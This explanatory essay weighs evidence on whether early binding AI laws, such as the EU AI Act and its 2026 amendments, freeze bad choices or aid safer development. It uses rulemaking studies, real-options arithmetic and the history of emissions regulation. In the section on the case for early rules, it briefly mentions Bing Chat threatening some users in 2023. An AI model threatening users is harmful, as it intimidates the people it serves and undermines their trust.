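# Did Early Binding AI Rules Freeze Bad Choices or Make Development Safer? The Evidence

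## What counts as an early binding rule, and how to tell freezing from shaping

Governments have legislated about artificial intelligence since at least 2011, when Nevada passed the first US state law on self-driving cars, which included a definition of AI. Most AI laws are much newer, and the broadest, the European Union's AI Act, dates from 2024. The drafters all had to choose definitions, numerical limits and duties for a technology that was still changing, often before engineers had agreed on how to test it. Critics argue that immature choices stay in force after the technology has changed. Defenders answer that early duties create the tests, data and trained staff that safer development needs. A third group cares less about a rule's timing than its design, especially how easy it is to correct later.

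A binding rule is a legal requirement that an authority can enforce, whether by fine, by court order or by keeping a product off the market. Voluntary codes and companies' own safety promises do not qualify. A workable test for "early" is whether lawmakers acted before there were agreed methods for checking compliance. The AI Act meets this test. Lawmakers adopted it in June 2024, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the first technical standard written to support it came out only in October 2026.

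### Who can change what, and how fast

A legal duty on an AI developer usually rests on several layers of documents, and different people have the power to change each layer.

Statutes are at the top, and only a legislature can amend them. In the EU, the Commission, which is the executive, proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council of member governments must both agree to it. In the 2019–2024 term, this took an average of 17 months when the two agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication, but amending it was much faster. The Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and a political agreement followed in under six months, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The changes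 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before many of the Act's duties would otherwise have begun. So a statute can be amended in eight months when there is a pressing deadline. In other places, the legislative calendar limits how soon a law can be changed. Nevada's legislature, for example, holds a regular session only every other year.

Regulators write detailed rules under powers granted by statute. US federal agencies must generally publish a proposal and take public comments first, though they may skip this step when they find good cause, according to *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, but cautioned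 that they were not representative. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days. Much of the gap arises because GAO counted from when an agency began work on a rule, while Cato counted from the first published notice. Extra stages also lengthen the process. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules that began with an additional advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. One to four years is a fair expectation for a typical US regulation.

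The EU can use a lighter instrument, the delegated act, which lets the Commission change specified details of a law without a full legislative procedure. A delegated act cannot change the law's essential elements, and Parliament or Council can revoke the power, according to the European Commission's *Implementing acts*. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state and then gives Parliament and Council three months to object, which either can extend by three more. With the usual four weeks of public feedback, the formal steps take four to seven months on top of the drafting. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or Council objects, whereas a sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

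The Commission may change only certain parts of the AI Act this way. These include the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model's developer owes extra duties, but not the definitions in Article 3, which can therefore be harder to correct. When lawmakers concluded that the definition of a "safety component" drew too many systems into the high-risk category, they had to amend the statute, which they did through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

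Technical standards rank lower still. They specify how to build or test something, and most come from private bodies. In the EU the most important kind is the harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed one and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. The burden of disproving this falls on the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, but it told the EU Ombudsman, in reply to a complaint about transparency, that it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

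A standard takes 6.1 years on average to go from request to citation, according to *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations drafting the AI Act's standards. The figure comes from a Commission evaluation and covers writing a standard for the first time. Revising one may well take less. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, and the drafters missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Standards have the least formal rank of the layers, but the delay held up the Act itself, and lawmakers listed it among their reasons for amending the Act in July 2026. The first standard, on quality management, followed only that October, with the rest still in development.

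Whether a law freezes a standard also depends on how the law cites it. A dynamic reference points to the current version of an outside standard, so the law's meaning changes with each revision. But when a US federal regulation incorporates a publication by reference, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the reference to the approved edition. If a regulation cites a 2020 test method and the standards body replaces that method in 2023, the 2020 version still applies until the agency updates the regulation.

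Guidance, an agency's published reading of a rule, is the easiest instrument to change because the agency can reissue it without a new law, but it does not formally bind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) is also voluntary, and following it brings no presumption of compliance. Agencies may come to rely too heavily on such instruments. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that US agencies facing burdensome procedures turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which weakens transparency and accountability.

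### What "frozen" can mean

Dickinson takes "ossification" from a 1992 article by the law professor Thomas McGarity, and uses it for rulemaking so weighed down by procedure that agencies cannot or will not update their rules. A broader sense is more useful for AI, covering any rule that stays in force, or continues to shape behaviour, after the facts behind it have changed, because changing the rule is slow or difficult. The pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it, is a cause of ossification but differs from it because a legislature can close the gap.

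People who call a rule ossified may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The simplest sign of freezing is that the rule's text did not change. Anyone can check this by comparing versions of the law, but unchanged text proves little alone, since a rule that still fits needs no revision. A critic also has to show that the facts behind the rule have changed.

Another claim is that the text changed too late. Supporting it requires the date the mismatch became plain, the date it was corrected, and some account of what harm the delay did. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and new measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) presents this as a striking case of rapid obsolescence, but it could as easily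 be called a regulator responding in under nine months. The paper's most concrete evidence is that the term "deep synthesis" never caught on, which is a weaker failing than a duty that no longer works.

US scholars have had the same trouble with federal regulations. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, examined rules from all federal agencies since 1983 and found no indication that procedure systematically hampers rulemaking. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, responds to a companion study by the same pair. It proposes asking people who know each agency's field whether the delays do damage, and concludes that by this measure the problem is serious. The disagreement is more about how much delay is too much than about how long rulemaking takes.

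The last claim is that the text changed but practice stayed fixed on the old version. Buyers may keep demanding an obsolete certificate, or auditors may keep using a checklist from the first edition. Evidence of this has to come from contracts, forms and audits, because comparing statutes won't reveal it.

### What "safer" can mean, and the missing comparison

The defenders' claim also has three versions. The weakest is that a rule created tests or data, such as a laboratory method, a reporting form or a public file of accidents. Together with standards and trained auditors, these make up testing infrastructure. This version is the easiest to establish, because records usually show who asked for the test and under what authority. A stronger version is that developers changed what they did, for instance by delaying a release or fixing a fault they would have shipped, and the strongest is that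 harm fell.

Those last two claims depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Researchers can only estimate this through comparisons, and good comparisons are hard to find in AI. Developers may already have been doing voluntarily what the law came to require, so a study could wrongly credit the law for their behavior. Several laws may also take effect close together. EU duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's law on the largest developers took effect in January 2026, so a change a company made that winter could be a response to either or both. Firms also act before a law applies. If a company rebuilds its testing a year ahead of the deadline, a study comparing the months before and after the deadline will find no effect, even though the law caused the change.

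The standard remedy is to compare against a similar group that the rule didn't cover, such as firms just below a threshold or a neighbouring state with no such law. This works adequately for hiring software in one city but badly for the most advanced AI models, because only a handful of companies build them and those companies sell nearly everywhere.

Critics who say an early rule froze a bad choice also need a counterfactual. A rule can stay the same for ten years for reasons other than its early adoption. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes this point about US regulations that wait a long time under White House review. It is impossible to tell from one slow rule whether the delay came from the review, policy uncertainty or a dispute inside the agency. Separating these causes requires variation across many rules.

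### Counting the years to revision

Three facts worth recording for every rule can be settled without a counterfactual: the years from adoption to the first substantive revision, the route of that revision (statute, agency regulation, delegated act, court ruling or repeal), and whether the rule ever applied. A revision is substantive if it changes whom the rule covers, what it requires, or a definition or number on which either depends. Renumbering does not count, and neither does postponement alone, which is recorded under whether the rule applied. A rule that has never been revised stays in the record as "none after so many years", because dropping such rules would make law look quicker to change than it is.

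In an invented example, a country adopts an act on 1 March 2020 requiring anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10^23 FLOP to run a safety test and file the result. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number performed during training. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass this threshold in about 28 hours. The duty is to begin on 1 March 2022, but no agreed test exists by then, so parliament postpones it by a year. In June 2023 the regulator issues guidance on how to count FLOP. On 1 September 2024 it uses a power in the act to raise the threshold to 10^24.

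The rule's first substantive revision came after four and a half years. An agency made it by regulation, and it applied from March 2023 after one postponement. The postponement and the guidance do not change the four-and-a-half-year count.

The claim that the text never changed is therefore false. Whether it changed too late depends on when ordinary commercial systems passed the limit. If they were passing 10^23 by mid-2021, the number was out of date for more than three years, though it bound anyone for only the last 18 months. If buyers in 2026 still insist on a filed test for every model above the old limit, practice has frozen around a number that the law has dropped. The act's defenders can point to the filed results, which are clearly new data. Showing that the act made developers test more would require knowing what testing they did in 2019, and showing that it made anyone safer would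 require accident figures from somewhere without the act.

The interval is an imperfect measure. A short one may mean that officials were attentive, that the first version was so poor it proved unworkable for the people it covered, or that an industry lobbied successfully. Speed figures can also mislead. Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise* that the US Environmental Protection Agency generally finished its rules in 1.5 to 2 years, but noted that the agency might look quick because it was avoiding the contentious ones.

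These are the rules to which the measure applies, by date of adoption:

- **1976 (US) and 1993 (EU), with many later revisions:** medical device rules, which came to cover software.
- **2011, Nevada:** the state's self-driving car law, with its definition of AI.
- **2018, US:** a federal definition of AI in that year's defence authorisation act.
- **2020, US:** a second federal definition, in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021.
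- **2021, New York City:** Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.
- **2023, US:** Executive Order 14110, which included reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- **2024, EU:** the AI Act.
- **2024, Colorado:** a law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.
- **2025, California:** SB 53, on safety disclosure and incident reporting by the largest AI developers.

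## The case that early rules lock in mistakes

Most of the people who make this case about AI are American, and most distrust technology-specific law in general. The fullest version is Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) is shorter, and compares detailed AI statutes to wet cement poured during an earthquake. Thierer (2025) took a similar argument to Congress for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (Stout, 2025) makes a similar argument for a wider audience. Stout directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, which also favours light regulation. None of them denies that AI can do harm, but they claim that legislators acting now will get details wrong,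 and that those details will outlast the technology they were written for.

### How a first draft becomes permanent

The argument starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Critics of early AI law emphasize how little governments know at the start, while defenders emphasize how hard change becomes later. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

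The EU's AI Act is the critics' favourite example of legislating in ignorance. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how its drafters began with rules for finished systems in particular uses, then had to add duties for general-purpose models when those models became dominant. Some of these duties are tied to training compute. Developers then found large gains in letting models compute for longer while answering, which a measure of training compute does not include.

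Dickinson makes a stronger claim than Collingridge, using the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and never reaches a central authority. Someone writing rules for self-driving cars would need to know the limits of the sensors, which engineers could explain, but also how much risk people in each town accept, which the people themselves may not know until they have to choose. If that knowledge never reaches the legislature, waiting will not supply it, and a statute passed in 2035 would have the same defect as one passed in 2025. Dickinson therefore recommends leaving most of the work to courts, which would apply general law on negligence, fraud and defective products case by case.

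After the first law passes, other legislatures borrow from it. The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (2025) found that bills in Texas and Virginia drew heavily on the EU's approach, including its "high-risk" category. But Thierer complains that state bills define shared terms such as "consequential decisions" inconsistently, and that many do not even agree on what AI is. So a poor category may spread quickly while its wording varies, and correcting it in one state does not correct it in the others.

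A large market can also spread a rule even if no other state copies it. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture. Manufacturers selling nationwide found it simplest to meet that standard everywhere, which they did by adding flame retardants that researchers later linked to health risks. California did not drop the open-flame test that led to the use of these chemicals until 2013.

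An early rule can also gain defenders among the firms that comply with it. Compliance costs are largely fixed, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* stresses, so a start-up needs much the same legal analysis as a large company. Once an established firm has paid, the rule costs it little and keeps out rivals who have not. Consultants and auditors also earn money from the rule. Companies that have not been founded yet would have reason to oppose it, but they cannot lobby. This is a standard argument in the economics of regulation, but none of these writers documents an AI rule that survived because compliant firms fought for it. In AI, the most visible industry lobbying has been against new duties.

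Finally, changing a law takes a majority, so a faulty statute stays in force by default, and its sponsors may not want to admit the fault. Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with hackers in mind. In 1996 Congress extended it to "protected computers", a term broad enough to cover nearly any machine on the internet. The Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so once every office ran on computers with usage policies, an employee who checked personal email at work was arguably committing a federal offence. Appeals courts disagreed about this for years, until the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading 6–3 in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

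The correction came from a court, 35 years after enactment. But the case fits the theory imperfectly. Congress revised the law after ten years and made the problem worse. The problem also came from a loose phrase, whereas Dickinson recommends broad standards over precise rules in fast-changing fields.

### What agencies can still fix after *Loper Bright*

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency could reinterpret an old term as technology changed, even if Congress did not act. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and they treat its meaning as fixed when Congress enacted it.

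Broadband regulation is an example of this effect. In 1996 Congress wrote the categories "information service" and "telecommunications service" into law, and the Federal Communications Commission changed its position several times on which one covered internet access. Only the telecommunications category allowed strict rules requiring providers to treat all traffic equally. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, applying *Loper Bright*, held that broadband is an information service and struck down the Commission's latest rules. Now only Congress or the Supreme Court can change that classification.

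Courts could treat a vague definition of AI in a federal statute the same way. Congress can avoid this by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term, because *Loper Bright* still requires courts to respect such a grant and check only that the agency stayed within it. The ruling therefore strengthens the lock-in argument mainly against statutes that leave terms vague without specifying who may update them, and it has no bearing on EU law.

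### Does American rulemaking really ossify?

Even an agency with clear authority must follow the required procedure to issue a new rule. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) blamed the growing burden of that procedure mainly on "hard look" review, in which judges demand a detailed justification for each choice an agency makes. Agencies respond by compiling enormous records, and they delay rules, abandon them, or regulate by less open means. McGarity did not oppose regulation, and a later restatement of the argument, *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, which wants stronger public protections. Critics of early AI rules use this theory about why agencies regulate too little as a reason not to start regulating AI.

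For two decades the theory rested mostly on case studies. Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested it more broadly in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. They identified every rule the US Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, which gave them 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout that period. They then compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

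The average number of rules issued each year rose by more than half between the earlier and later periods, and the share of proposals that became final rules barely changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. But rulemaking slowed sharply. Among proposals that became rules, about 80% did so within 200 days in the earlier period, compared with about 40% in the later one. The shares that did so within a year were roughly 90% and 65%. The researchers judged the overall evidence for ossification mixed and fairly weak, since most rules still took less than a year.

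The volume figures offer limited reassurance. Output at the Fish and Wildlife Service rose by more than 170%, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required it to issue rules protecting particular species. Such a count mostly reflects what Congress required. As the study acknowledges, it cannot show how many rules officials never proposed because the process looked too painful.

Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered federal agencies beyond Interior. It found that procedural requirements may even speed rules up, though the effect may weaken or reverse as a proposal ages.

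Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied to the Interior study in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argues that the study started timing rules too late. Agencies do much of their work before publishing a proposal, because courts may strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 air pollution rules and found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce also rejects 1975 as a dividing line, because the Supreme Court removed some procedural burdens in 1973 and again in 1978. He prefers a comparison with the steamboat safety board that Congress set up in 1852, which wrote rules without judicial review and cut explosions by 80% within five years.

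Pierce's most important objection is that the theory was always about roughly a hundred contested, high-stakes rules a year, not routine ones. This is hard to reconcile with the first objection, which stretches the pollution figures to suggest that Interior's rules really took six to eight years. If routine rules move quickly, those figures should not apply to them. Pierce also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules, so the claim about them rested on a few cases.

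The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Routine American rules mostly get through, though more slowly than they once did, and contested ones can take many years. An unopposed technical correction could be fairly quick, but a change to the threshold that decides which AI companies owe expensive duties would probably be contested. Slow procedure would also delay the first rule, which matters for the argument that governments should wait.

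### The value of waiting

Stout and The Dispatch both defend waiting with an idea from finance called a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The option has value when the investor expects to learn something before deciding and could not easily undo a bad choice. A legislature that holds off on a rule keeps such an option, and uses it up by enacting the rule.

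Suppose a legislature is considering an audit duty for some class of AI systems. There is an even chance that the duty will suit the technology as it develops. If it does, adopting it now brings a net benefit of 100. Otherwise, it does a net harm of 60 because nobody can get it repealed. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so the rule would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if two years of experience would reveal whether the duty fits, the legislature could wait and adopt it only if it does. If the delay reduces the benefit by 30, waiting is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35.

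Waiting wins by 15, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | Act now | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 20 | 35 |
| Legislators repeal a misfiring rule after it has cost 20, not 60 | 40 | 35 |
| Delay loses 70 of the benefit, not 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Legislators have only an even chance of passing the rule later | 20 | 17.5 |

The last row shows a problem with the critics' argument. They say mistakes last because legislatures struggle to muster majorities and agencies move slowly, but the same obstacles would stop a legislature from acting once it had learned what to do. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of passing the rule later is above about 57%. The second row shows why so much of the argument depends on how hard laws are to change, since there is little reason to wait if mistakes are easy to correct.

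Thierer wants lawmakers to enact a "learning period moratorium" on certain new AI-specific rules at federal, state and local level. Existing law on matters such as discrimination and consumer protection would still apply. The pause would give smaller firms and open-source developers room to grow, and officials time to find out which problems need legislation. As precedents, Thierer cites Congress's 1998 ban on new state and local taxes aimed at internet access and online commerce, and its 2004 limits on federal safety rules for people aboard commercial spaceflights.

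Neither precedent shows that a pause ends when the learning is done. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight restriction now runs until 2028. Stout credits the spaceflight pause with helping companies such as SpaceX grow, but that pause covered only the safety of people on board. Regulators kept licensing launches to protect people on the ground, and SpaceX grew mainly by launching satellites and cargo.

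The House of Representatives tried to apply the idea to AI in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the ban covered nearly any state law regulating AI models or systems, with exceptions such as generally applicable laws. By comparison, the 1978 law that deregulated airlines blocked state rules only on rates, routes and services. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI ban. That December Republican leaders kept a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, and Reason (2025) judged that a separate bill would probably fall short of the 60 votes needed in the Senate.

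The case for the moratorium also combines two complaints that need different remedies. Stout cites a projection that differing state privacy laws cost the US economy $98–112 billion a year. That cost comes from having many rules at once, and a single federal statute would remove it however early Congress passed it. Stout also says that regulation acts like a 2.5% tax on profits and cuts innovation by 5.4%. Those figures match a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues of French labour rules that begin at 50 employees, and they measure the burden of regulation, whether early or late.

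Leicht thinks too little is known about AI's future for comprehensive regulation, yet opposed the moratorium on AI rules because governments might suddenly need to act. Leicht would start with measures that make sense however the technology develops, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protections.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

The Cato Institute describes the long-run loss from regulating AI as the products that never appear, which nobody can observe directly. The best-known attempt to estimate such a loss concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that launches of new ones fell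 by half in the following quarters.

Many of the lost apps had few users, so the study also estimated the value of the losses. It modelled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, then compared long-run outcomes with and without the law. Estimated app use and the value consumers got from apps were both about a third lower under the GDPR. The loss is large because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer unexpected hits.

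The estimates depend heavily on timing because the law reached almost any app with European users, leaving no similar group of unaffected apps for comparison. The model also leaves out any privacy gains.

The study does not test lock-in. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so Europe was not legislating early, and the apps disappeared because of the law's immediate requirements. The study's evidence on how a fixed compliance cost affects small developers with little revenue does apply to AI, for example to those building products on other companies' models. It is much less relevant to the few companies training the most advanced models, for whom an audit costs little compared with training. The AI Act's heavier duties are also narrower, applying to listed uses and the largest models, while the GDPR covered almost anything that handled personal data.

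Relying on courts, as critics of early rules prefer, can also deter innovation. The National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers sharply reduced innovation in the medical implants that used their materials. The article presents this as a warning about regulation, but the decline came from the threat of lawsuits, which Dickinson and Frazier would rely on.

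### What the view predicts

If early rules lock in mistakes, the first legal definitions of AI should have kept their flaws for years, and later laws should have repeated those flaws even after people pointed them out. Compute thresholds should have stayed the same while ordinary models passed them. Dickinson and Frazier expect this to happen with bills in California and New York, which they say will come to cover many more models than their sponsors intended.

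Old regimes are the hardest test of this claim because firms have had decades to invest in them. If the claim is right, medical device rules should have gone long periods without revision, and established manufacturers should have resisted changes. *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025), from the International Center for Law & Economics, adds that existing federal rules often assume a human is doing the work, so they can be expected to obstruct automated systems that their drafters did not anticipate.

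The theory also implies that a law is easiest to fix before firms have spent money complying with it. Colorado's decision to rewrite its AI law before it took effect is therefore weak evidence against lock-in. It would be much stronger evidence if lawmakers or regulators corrected a rule soon after it stopped fitting the technology, even though it had bound an industry for years.

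## The case for early rules, and the view that design matters more than timing

Defenders of early rules argue that technology becomes difficult to change later, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. They also doubt that waiting brings knowledge. A few companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and have little reason to publish it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never publicly explained what had caused it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write hazards down, because an opponent in court could obtain the documents.

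This matters because the option to wait is valuable only if the legislature learns something in the meantime. In the earlier example, an audit duty is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a harm of 60, and two years' delay cuts the benefit to 70. If no company has to report anything, legislators may know no more after two years than they do now. They would then face the same gamble with a smaller benefit, worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, against 20 for acting at once. If they instead pass a reporting duty now and learn from the reports within two years whether audits would work, waiting on the audits is worth 35 again, minus the cost of the reports. That beats an immediate audit duty as long as the reports cost less than 15.

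Casper and colleagues make the same point by separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposed goals include registering large models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States had fully met one, by having an AI safety institute.

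They call the danger of requiring paperwork from the wrong company practically negligible. That is fair for the few companies training the largest models, but less so for a start-up, because compliance costs are largely fixed.

Some of the people they criticise have moved towards their position. In a 2024 article they criticise, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues called for strong evidence before any "highly committal policy". The next year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) backed publication duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, partly to give later policymakers better evidence. Leicht, who opposes comprehensive AI law for now, supports similar measures. The sharper dispute is over substantive rules.

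### Learning by regulating

Regulatory learning happens when officials and companies apply a rule, find out how the technology works and where the rule fails, and use that knowledge to improve the rule. American limits on car emissions are a good example. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, but let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. This was hard to judge because a 1969 legal settlement barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls.

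Five manufacturers applied for a suspension, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), so the agency had to assess the technology itself and hold hearings. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* finds that this work, between 1972 and 1975, established for both industry and officials how far the technology had come. Without a deadline to enforce, the agency would have had little reason to do it.

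AI regulators also start with little inside knowledge. Private money has paid for almost all of AI's development, as Neuillé points out, whereas governments helped build the early internet.

The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under official supervision, and names "evidence-based regulatory learning" as one of the purposes. Regulators can also learn from certification, market surveillance, penalties and court appeals, though coordinating the lessons across national authorities is a major problem, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). The Digital Omnibus moved the sandbox deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on learning under the Act. Lawmakers therefore made their first large revision of the Act before member states had to run the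 experiments meant to inform such revisions.

### Rules that force new technology

Test methods are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so each company has a reason to let another pay for them. A legal duty to test makes every covered company a customer, which gives laboratories and suppliers a market.

Technology-forcing rules apply the same logic to inventions. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as mandating a standard that companies cannot meet with existing technology. The 1970 emissions limits did this and let carmakers choose the method. Most chose the catalytic converter, which appeared on new cars in 1975.

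Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, measured the response by counting patents. They identified 2,098 successful US applications by companies for emission-control inventions between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, then rose again as California and Congress tightened the limits.

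Carmakers had fought the original deadlines, and in 1977 Congress postponed the 90% cut in emissions until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. Patenting was already falling by then, but the delay may help explain why it kept falling until 1981. Lee and colleagues found that higher EPA estimates of compliance costs went with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when stricter rules were on the way, but not in the years of delay between. Both carmakers and component suppliers responded, which supports the claim that a legal requirement creates a market.

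Patent counts don't measure whether the air improved. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026), though that figure reflects five decades of tightening rules, including stricter state rules in California.

The comparison with AI has an important weakness, which is that AI has no accepted unit of safety. Congress could demand a percentage cut in emissions because engineers could already measure exhaust in grams per mile on a standard driving test, which California had introduced in the 1960s. Legislators cannot yet set a similar target for AI and leave developers to work out how to meet it. Technology-forcing rules can also work slowly even when the goal is clear. Gerard and Lave compare the emissions limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate and argue that the result depends heavily on how officials implement such a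 rule. Airbags for both front seats became compulsory in cars only with the 1998 models, after Congress intervened.

### Rules that pay for themselves

The Porter hypothesis, named after business scholar Michael Porter, is that strict, well-designed regulation prompts innovations that offset its cost. The emissions patents support the weak version, that regulation leads to innovation. The strong version is that regulated firms also become more productive.

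*Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998) tested the strong version by comparing oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air-quality rules in the United States, with refineries elsewhere. Between 1979 and 1992, each local rule cost a plant about $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet productivity at the Los Angeles refineries rose sharply between 1987 and 1992, while it fell in other regions. The rise returned them to the national average after an earlier decline, so part of it may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

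If the cleaner equipment was so productive, refineries elsewhere should have bought it voluntarily. Berman and Bui suggest that those refineries were holding a real option by waiting to see whether a large, irreversible investment would pay off. If so, the rule pushed the Los Angeles plants to invest while the others waited. The critics use the same theory to argue the opposite, counting the lost option only as a cost.

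The refineries are a favourable example, and the OECD calls the evidence for the hypothesis inconclusive. Across more than 2,000 published estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness, the most likely result is no statistically significant effect. This is a reason to doubt that AI safety rules must make the industry less productive, but it doesn't show that they will pay for themselves.

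### What hardens during the wait

Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as a case where governments missed the chance to act early. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Officials dealt with incidents one at a time, and the insecure design stayed in place as the network became commercial.

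Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute that Dickinson uses as a warning against laws written for one moment in technology. Bommasani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that without security rules the courts could punish Morris but did not address the vulnerabilities. The case is good evidence that early technical choices last, but weaker evidence that a security law in the 1970s would have improved them. The US government had built the network, so ignorance cannot fully explain why officials did not act.

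Industry can also use a delay to organise. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with 1965 testimony urging Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The California report notes that weaker federal tobacco regulation then overrode stronger state efforts, a precedent that counts against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. But a demand for evidence can be sincere, and people who want more evidence about AI are often disputing predictions, whereas tobacco companies were obscuring research on harm that had already occurred.

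Several American politicians want AI rules passed quickly. "We failed on social media," Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), which calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for urgent rules the same month, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November and said on 3 December, "We are running out of time" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

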